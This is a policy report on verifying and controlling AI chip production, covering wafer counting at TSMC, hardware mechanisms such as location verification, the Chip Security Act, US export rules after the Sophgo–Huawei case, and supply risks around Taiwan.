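Scher and colleagues write that most AI chips come from versions of TSMC's 5 nm process, which probably only two or three plants support. If these plants together finished 100,000 wafers a month (a round number for illustration, not a TSMC figure), the undeclared wafers would be 2% of one month's output, or less than 0.2% of a year's. To have a 95% chance of detecting them, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, inspectors would need a count with a standard error of about 600 wafers, which is 0.6% of the month's output or 0.05% of the year's. If the plants made twice as many wafers, these percentages would halve.

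Sensors that count individual wafers could plausibly be this accurate, but estimates based on chemical and gas use probably could not, because that use varies between chips and production steps.

A fab could hide working dies even if inspectors counted every wafer, because it could lie about its yield. If 80% of dies work but the fab declares 60%, it can hide about 13 good dies per wafer, or 100,000 across roughly 8,000 declared wafers. Inspectors would therefore have to watch the testing and confirm that the fab destroys the dies it reports as failures.

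Inspecting vehicles as they leave a chip factory would help less than it did at missile plants. Under a 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, inspectors could weigh and sometimes X-ray vehicles leaving former missile plants. A hundred thousand bare H100 dies, however, take up only about 65 litres, the volume of a large suitcase. The incentive to smuggle them would also be strong. The foundry would charge about $34 million for the 2,000 wafers needed to make them, at an estimated $17,000 per wafer for the 5 nm node. The finished chips would sell for about $3 billion at the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give.

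The dies would still need high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging. Scher and colleagues also want to monitor memory production, which would give inspectors a second count to compare with the first.

The MIRI treaty would require far greater precision than this example. It bans clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, and one undeclared wafer would provide three times that many chips. A count that is only accurate on average would not be enough to enforce this limit, so inspectors would have to account for every wafer.

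Random inspections are useful against another kind of cheating, in which an owner diverts or tampers with chips that are already on the register. If *M* of *N* registered chips are missing, Baker's formula gives the number of random checks needed for a probability *p* of finding at least one:

*n* = ln(1 − *p*)/ln(1 − *M*/*N*)

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. If all were on the register and 100,000 had gone missing, inspectors would need 464 checks for a 90% chance of detecting the loss. If only 1,000 were missing, they would need about 46,500 checks for the same chance. Checks cannot reveal chips that were never on the register, so sampling cannot replace monitoring at the fab.

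### Building rules into the chip

A register records who owns a chip but not what the owner does with it. Hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features built into a chip or its firmware, could help check compliance with rules or enforce them after the sale.

The most developed of these proposals is location verification. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres from the server. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

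Engineers have tested a basic version on the H100, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own, which will reportedly appear first on its Blackwell chips. An owner could slow a chip's replies to make its location less certain, or use an unusually fast private line to make it seem closer to the server than it is. Hackers might also take over the servers. The method cannot track a chip in transit, although a chip that never comes online at its destination would be suspicious.

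A renewable licence would give the user more reason to cooperate, because the chip would stop or slow down when the licence ran out. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a design by James Petrie that spreads thousands of security blocks across the chip. Each block contains fewer than 40,000 transistors and deducts the chip's work from an allowance. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1% of an H100.

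Designers could also limit how fast chips exchange data. Training a large model requires much more communication between chips than running one, so slow links could leave chips useful for running existing models but poor at training new ones. Scher and colleagues include this limit in their treaty, though they base it on the algorithms of 2025, and new training methods might need less communication.

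Finally, chips could keep signed records of their use, as in Shavit's scheme. According to Ansari, a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND found that the H100 has counters for its calculations and data transfers. But Nvidia intended these for debugging, and firmware can access them, so Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined cheat. The 2025 papers on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees propose a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure, which would monitor everything that enters and leaves the AI chip. This processor would be easier to protect than thousands of scattered blocks, but an attacker who broke into it would defeat the whole system. Nobody has published how much the processor would slow the AI chip down.

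TSMC would have little say in these changes. The designer decides which circuits the chip contains, writes its firmware and controls its keys. Nvidia can add location checks to existing chips through a software update, with no change at the fab. TSMC would manufacture any new circuits and, if governments asked, refuse designs without them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that foundries give designers the technical rules for each process and can see much of the resulting designs. A foundry could therefore report whether a design has a required security block, but it could not verify firmware that the designer changes later.

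A suspicious government would also worry that the designer or the foundry had hidden a flaw in the chip. Shavit suggests making the security circuits' designs open source so that rivals could inspect them for themselves. Inspectors would still have to check that the finished chip matches the published design.

### Security, shutdowns and trust

Most of these mechanisms are far from ready. Ansari rates 20 of them and finds that the ones a treaty would need most, such as built-in meters and automatic enforcement, are the least mature. *Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated how long such mechanisms would take. Ansari cites its estimate as 18 months to four years of development, then four years for enough of the new chips to spread. Scher and colleagues cite two to five years from the same report, for mechanisms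 that could resist a state cheating in secret. In late 2025 they knew of no significant progress towards these since the report came out.

Ansari responds to doubts about security by arguing that a chip need not be tamper-proof, provided that tampering leaves traces an inspector can find. Nuclear inspectors rely on seals in the same way. This works where inspectors can visit, but is much less useful for chips smuggled into a country that refuses inspectors entry.

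Remote shutdown is a more serious worry for buyers. Whoever controls the licences could disable a customer's data centre for political reasons, and a hacker who stole the keys could disable it too. The MIRI draft would let its executive council, which would initially consist of the United States and China, disable chips whose compliance it could not verify. Other countries would have good reason to hesitate before depending on such chips. A chip that only reports its location avoids much of this danger, but a location check can easily be turned into an off switch. *The Closing Window* (2026), for example, suggests that governments require new AI chips to prove their location in order to function.

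New mechanisms also do nothing about most chips already in use. Shavit acknowledged in 2023 that hundreds of thousands of AI chips had been sold, many without the necessary security features. Some may accept firmware updates, but a government would have to find them first. Koopmanschap and Barten report that hundreds of thousands to millions of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count have no known owner. Shavit argued that old chips matter less as new ones improve, though they could still be enough for abilities that need only a fixed amount of computing power.

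### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in May 2025, is the closest the United States has come to requiring one of these mechanisms. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by voice vote on 26 March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

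The committee's version is milder than much of the debate suggests. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that location checks by signal are only one way to comply, since the Commerce Department could accept periodic inspections instead. The department would have up to a year after enactment to require some form of security for exported chips, up from 180 days in the original bill. Stronger mechanisms would be optional and might arrive as late as four years after enactment. The department could also choose to keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it. This would resemble the registry that researchers proposed, but it would leave out chips that stay in the United States.

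Chipmakers have disputed whether tracking would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia's work on location software makes Foster's account plausible, though software that works for willing customers may not stop smugglers.

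Other critics worry about security. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location features could give attackers a new way into the systems that use the chips. Nvidia has also said that it wants no backdoors, kill switches or spyware. In reply, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause saying the bill does not require any mechanism that might hinder a chip's function. The clause answers the complaint about kill switches, but not the concern that software flaws could let attackers in.

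The Center for AI Safety Action Fund also argues that reliable location checks would let US companies export more chips, because officials could approve sales they would otherwise block for fear of smuggling. Buyers would benefit only if officials approved more sales, which the checks do not guarantee.

By July 2026, supporters of the Chip Security Act expected to attach it to the Senate's annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office. It was still under negotiation in November. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signalled support for a group of bills restricting chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which cites Politico. Committee members want those bills in the defence package. The Chip Security Act was not yet law. Its requirements would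 apply to exported chips and would not create a system for counting TSMC's production.

### Treaties that reach the fab

Draft international agreements go much further. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals from 2024 and 2025. Seven include a registry of chip locations and six would track production, but only three include fab inspections and only two include a cap on output. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that fabs report their production volumes, chip specifications and sales to an international body, which would check the reports through regular and surprise audits. The registry would not itself block sales, but governments could use its data to refuse licences.

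The MIRI draft gives inspectors more power over the factories. They would track chips from the making of logic dies and memory through testing, packaging and assembly to a monitored data centre. Any plant where they could not do this would have to stop making AI chips. The executive council could also limit the world's yearly production, leaving enough to replace old chips and modestly expand approved uses. Unlike the quota that Sastry and colleagues discussed, this cap has a military purpose, which is to stop a country from stockpiling chips and then leaving the treaty to race ahead.

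The draft treats chipmaking equipment more strictly than chips, because a fab can supply a country for many years while a chip is useful for only a few. Members could normally buy chips from one another, but sales of equipment would need the council's unanimous consent. Scher and colleagues suggest banning the production of new AI chips if monitoring proves impossible. They admit that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. Its members would also have to agree on who could authorise inspections in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory.

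Like Sastry and colleagues, Koopmanschap and Barten doubt that anyone could build an advanced fab in secret today, so they think controls on new production could work. They are less confident about finding existing chips, because satellites may miss data centres below about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. As the computing power needed for a dangerous model falls, inspectors must find smaller data centres. On their analysis, the search for hidden chips would fail well before the monitoring of fabs did.

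## TSMC under United States export rules (2024–2026)

Plans to count chips at the factory rely on the foundry knowing whose chips it is making. TSMC did not know whose chips it was making when it worked for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, in 2023 and 2024.

### How Huawei got its dies

TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart to identify their components, opened an Ascend 910B, then Huawei's most advanced AI processor, and found a die that TSMC had apparently made. TechNode's *Huawei AI chip possibly made by TSMC triggering US export control investigation* (2024) reports that TSMC itself contacted the US Commerce Department and said it knew of no investigation into the company. The die matched one that TSMC had been making for Sophgo, a firm with ties to the cryptocurrency-mining equipment seller Bitmain,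 and TSMC halted the shipments. Sophgo denied any direct business with Huawei and sent TSMC its own report to clear its name, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*.

US officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that TSMC had made more than two million of the dies and that Huawei had them all, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. TrendForce's *TSMC Could Face $1B+ Penalty in U.S. Probe over Chips* (2025) cites analysts who put the number of matching chips at nearly three million. In a 2026 letter, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China valued the wafers at roughly $500 million. Together, these estimates imply about $170 to $250 per die, which is consistent with the $233 that CSET's cost model gave for a large AI chip at 7 nm. Huawei's later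 910C combines two such dies, so two million would be enough for at most one million processors.

US law allows fines of up to twice the value of illegal transactions, which on $500 million of wafers would be $1 billion. South China Morning Post's *TSMC could face US$1 billion fine over chip* reported that a settlement could cost that much or more. It also noted the awkward timing, just after President Trump announced a 32% tariff on Taiwanese goods. In its August 2026 letter, the committee still described the penalty as "potential". By then, TSMC had cut ties with other customers over similar concerns.

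A foundry may know little about what its dies are for. In the preamble to its Foundry Due Diligence Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) explained that contracts can forbid a foundry to analyse a customer's design file, and that even with the file it can be hard to work out how fast the chip will be. It added that a customer can order a modest-looking die and have another company package it into something much more powerful. BIS had earlier told foundries to treat the combination of more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory as a warning sign, but later found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance threshold for export controls.

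TSMC had less excuse than most foundries would for making Sophgo's chip, which closely resembled the original Ascend 910 that TSMC had made for Huawei. The public record does not show whether anyone at TSMC compared the two designs. An outside laboratory found the match only after Huawei had the chips.

The case also shows a limit of a chip registry. Even if TSMC had reported every die accurately, the registry would have listed two million of them under Sophgo's name. Only a later check on where the dies had gone would have revealed the problem.

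### The Foundry Due Diligence Rule

BIS published the rule on 16 January 2025, three months after the discovery, and foundries had to comply from 31 January. Before the rule, a foundry could rely heavily on what the customer told it about a chip. The rule requires a foundry or packaging firm to presume that any logic chip made at the 16/14 nm node or below is a controlled data-centre chip, unless it can show otherwise. The presumption also covers chips with newer transistors that rise above the surface of the wafer, whatever the manufacturer calls the node.

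BIS chose the node because the foundry can verify it without trusting anyone. The original rule offered three ways to overcome the presumption.

The simplest option is based on who designed the chip. BIS named 33 approved designers, among them Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Google's parent Alphabet and Taiwan's MediaTek. It also created a temporary category of authorised designers for companies headquartered in Taiwan or in most countries allied with the United States. These companies must agree to send the foundry information about themselves and their chips, which the foundry passes to BIS every quarter with the quantities sold. A company located in China, or with a parent there, cannot qualify for either group. BIS reasoned that such companies might come under heavy pressure to deceive the foundry.

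Other designers could rely on the chip's size. If the foundry packaged the chip itself outside China and the other countries under a US arms embargo, it could attest that the finished package contained fewer than 30 billion transistors. For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. (The preamble gives no figure for 2028.)

The third way used the same limits but let an approved packaging firm make the attestation. BIS approved 24 such firms, including TSMC, Samsung, Intel and ASE of Taiwan. These firms matter because they see the finished product. A package holding two dies of 20 billion transistors each would exceed the limit, even though each die would pass separately.

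The foundry calculates the transistor count itself instead of relying on the designer's figure. It multiplies the area of the die by the number of transistors the process can fit on each square millimetre. At about 91 million per mm², a commonly cited density for TSMC's first 7 nm process, the 30-billion-transistor limit allows about 330 mm² of silicon, less than half the area of an H100's die.

Sophgo would have had trouble under these rules. It could not have become an approved designer, and TSMC could not have vouched for the final product because it was shipping Sophgo unpackaged dies. An approved packaging firm could have vouched for the finished chip only if it was small enough. But the rules still let Chinese designers use TSMC's advanced nodes for smaller chips.

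The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expected the rule to produce only 375 more licence applications a year, since most of the foundries' revenue comes from designers in the exempt countries. Vetting these designers took longer than planned. Designers could originally keep authorised status without applying for approved status until 13 April 2026. That month, BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December. After that, a company can keep authorised status for only 180 days from its application.

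### Eighteen months of doubt

The rule specified which chips foundries should presume were controlled, but the worldwide requirement to obtain a licence for those chips came from another regulation issued the same month, the AI Diffusion Rule. This reliance on a second regulation was a legal weakness. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, and a foundry could then argue that it no longer needed a licence to ship advanced dies to an unapproved designer outside China.

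On 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) partly clarified the rules with guidance that advanced chips going to any company with a Chinese parent require a licence, even if the company itself is outside China. The guidance covers a subsidiary in Malaysia that buys finished Nvidia chips, but it does not clearly cover one that designs its own chip and has TSMC make it.

On 8 June Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, asked BIS to close that gap. In a letter quoted in Taipei Times' *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (2026), they warned that orders at the most advanced foundry could make the other controls meaningless. On 6 August John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, asked BIS to confirm that the Foundry Due Diligence Rule was still in force. He added that, to the committee's knowledge, TSMC and other foundries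 had followed it throughout. TSMC had a strong reason to be careful while it faced a possible billion-dollar penalty, but a foundry facing no such penalty might have read the law differently.

### One order before and after 19 November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded with a broad new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. The rule formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule and added licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for US-owned companies. It also restricted data centres abroad that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of processing performance, equivalent to about 760 H100s.

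The important change for foundries is that BIS closed the two routes based on transistor counts to designers located in, or with owners in, China, Russia, other listed countries and the five newly restricted ones (이, 2026, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*). Only approved or authorised designers in those places can still overcome the presumption. BIS wanted to stop Chinese companies from setting up designers in South-East Asia and dividing a large processor into chips that each stayed under the limit.

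Suppose a chip design firm in Singapore, owned by a company in Shanghai, asks TSMC to make a 7 nm AI chip. The die measures 300 mm², which gives a count of about 27 billion transistors. ASE will package the die in Taiwan, with no other dies and no high-bandwidth memory.

| Step | Before 19 November 2026 | From 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Presumption at 7 nm | Applies | Applies |
| Approved or authorised designer | Closed, because the parent is Chinese | Closed, for the same reason |
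| Packaging and attestation by TSMC | Open, because the count is under 30 billion | Closed |
| Packaging and attestation by ASE | Open, for the same reason | Closed |
| Outcome | No licence needed if the chip's real performance is also below the controlled level | US licence needed |

If the package held two of these dies, it would have about 55 billion transistors, and the order would have needed a licence under the old rule too. If the dies were made at 28 nm, the presumption would not apply on either date.

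A Singaporean designer with no Chinese owner also loses the transistor-count routes, but it can apply to become an approved designer. 이 notes that smaller designers without approved status were the main users of these routes, and that six of the 24 approved packaging firms are South Korean. The new rule will therefore also burden companies in allied countries that had nothing to do with Huawei.

TSMC immediately ordered a halt to affected work at 16 nm and below unless the customer obtained a US licence, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, adds that Chinese designers will generally be limited to 28 and 40 nm, and only for chips without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. TSMC said it would comply with the new regulations and declined to comment on market rumours. Samsung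 also suspended some shipments to Chinese customers, according to the Financial Times.

The Sophgo discovery had ended one supply of TSMC dies to China, but a separate source told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers still had access to TSMC's 7 nm process until that week. Reuters could not verify the arrangements.

The new rule still depends on TSMC knowing its customer. The routes open to a designer depend on where it is and who ultimately owns it, and a front company will lie about that. In its guidance, TSMC asks staff to examine parent companies, major shareholders, packaging firms and shipping routes, including for orders placed through companies in Taiwan, the United States, Europe and Japan. A company with a Taiwanese address and a concealed owner would be harder to catch than Sophgo, which was openly Chinese.

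### Nvidia's H200 and the foundry's capacity

In January 2026 the administration loosened its export rules for finished chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had normally refused licences to export advanced AI chips to China. BIS (2026) allowed case-by-case review for chips with a processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The new performance ceiling is more than four times the threshold of 4,800 that BIS set in October 2022.

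Among other conditions, exporters must certify that production for China will not divert foundry capacity from chips for US customers. This is a modest version of the allocation that compute governance researchers had proposed, because it treats TSMC's capacity as a scarce resource over which the US government has a say. But it is hard to see how an exporter such as Nvidia could prove what TSMC would otherwise have made. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, told reporters in June that "customer demand has outstripped what we can supply", according to the Taipei Times. If the relevant production lines are full, almost any wafer made for China displaces one for another customer.

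Together, the January and November rules let China buy some American AI chips but make it much harder for Chinese firms to have their own designs manufactured abroad. This resembles Khan and Flynn's idea of keeping China dependent on foreign chips, though it also gives China more computing power in the meantime.

### Other factories, memory and packaging

TSMC's importance depends on whether its customers could go elsewhere. It still dominated advanced fabrication in 2025, but rivals had won some business. In July 2025, Samsung signed a $16.5 billion contract to make Tesla's AI chips in Texas. In September, Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel but did not commit to moving GPU production to Intel's fabs.

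More orders for Samsung and Intel would weaken TSMC's hold on the market but would do little to reduce US control over it. Both companies come under the same BIS rules, and Samsung halted shipments in the same week as TSMC. Regulators would have to supervise three foundries instead of one. SMIC is the rival that matters for export controls, because BIS cannot order it to turn away Chinese customers.

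TSMC's Arizona plant changes where the company makes advanced chips more than it changes the company's position as a point of control. The plant began volume production at 4 nm in late 2024, and in October 2025 Nvidia displayed the first wafer of its Blackwell AI chips made there. At that stage the dies still had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging, so the United States did not yet have a domestic supply of finished chips from the plant.

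Based on Epoch AI's figures, packaging and memory probably limited the supply of AI chips more than fabrication did in 2025. A foundry could in principle divert wafers from phone chips to AI chips, but almost no packaging or memory capacity was left to divert. Wei's remarks in 2026 point to a wider shortage, so wafers may have become scarce too. TSMC controls much of the packaging, but other companies make the memory, which gives regulators a second chokepoint outside Taiwan.

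### Held back or spurred on

The argument that controls have held China back rests partly on the components in Huawei's products. Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that TechInsights opened several samples of the 910C a year after the Sophgo discovery and found TSMC dies in them, along with older high-bandwidth memory and parts from Samsung and SK Hynix. The samples cannot show what share of all 910Cs used foreign dies. Still, Huawei would have had little reason to build its best processor from a limited stock of banned parts if SMIC could have supplied enough good ones. The Chinese designers who were still using TSMC's 7 nm process in November 2026 also suggest that SMIC's supply was inadequate, since SMIC could make 7 nm chips too.

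Official estimates of Huawei's output were low, too. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 Ascend chips that year. The one million processors that Sophgo's dies could have supplied would equal five years of production at that rate. The comparison is rough, because some of the 200,000 may themselves have contained TSMC dies, and Kessler had an interest in showing that the controls worked. It still suggests that one failure of customer checks at TSMC could outweigh years of enforcement elsewhere.

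Those who think the controls have sped up China's chip industry point to the trend in production. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C processors in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025. Huawei may not meet that target, and some of the increase could again come from stockpiled parts. Still, when TSMC turns away a Chinese designer, SMIC gains a customer that can no longer choose the better foundry, along with revenue and practice at making AI chips. The November rule increases this effect because it affects companies that design chips in China but had relied on Taiwan to make them.

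Both accounts can be true, because the controls can leave China with fewer and worse AI chips today and a larger domestic industry later. Which effect matters more depends on how long SMIC needs to catch up without EUV machines, and on whether Chinese firms can make enough high-bandwidth memory, which BIS restricted further in December 2024. The evidence for the first effect is stronger so far, because it comes from chips that people have taken apart, while much of the evidence for the second comes from plans.

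### The risk to Taiwan

The Straits Times reports that China, which claims Taiwan, warned the United States of retaliation after the November rule. Taiwan's government has mostly supported the restrictions. In June 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC to its own list of companies to which Taiwanese firms may not export strategic goods without a permit, so US law is no longer TSMC's only legal reason for refusing to supply them. Taiwan is less willing to move its chip industry abroad. In October 2025 its vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, rejected a US proposal to split chip production equally between the two countries.

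The concentration that makes TSMC useful to regulators also makes the supply of AI chips fragile. A blockade of Taiwan could stop production without damaging any fabs, because the island imports nearly all its fuel and the factories need foreign chemicals, spare parts and engineers. Based on Epoch AI's production times, dies already at the packaging stage would keep deliveries going for about two months if the packaging plants could still operate. If the plants could not operate, or if ships and aircraft could not leave, deliveries would stop almost immediately.

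Such a crisis would hurt the United States and its allies more than China in one respect, since their AI companies depend far more on TSMC. Every Chinese order that TSMC refuses widens this difference and slightly reduces what Beijing would lose by disrupting the island. This probably influences China's decisions far less than its political aims do, and Chinese firms still buy older chips from TSMC. Production in Arizona would reduce the damage and bring more chips under ordinary US export law. But it would also make other countries less dependent on Taiwan, and many Taiwanese see that dependence as a reason for the United States to defend them.
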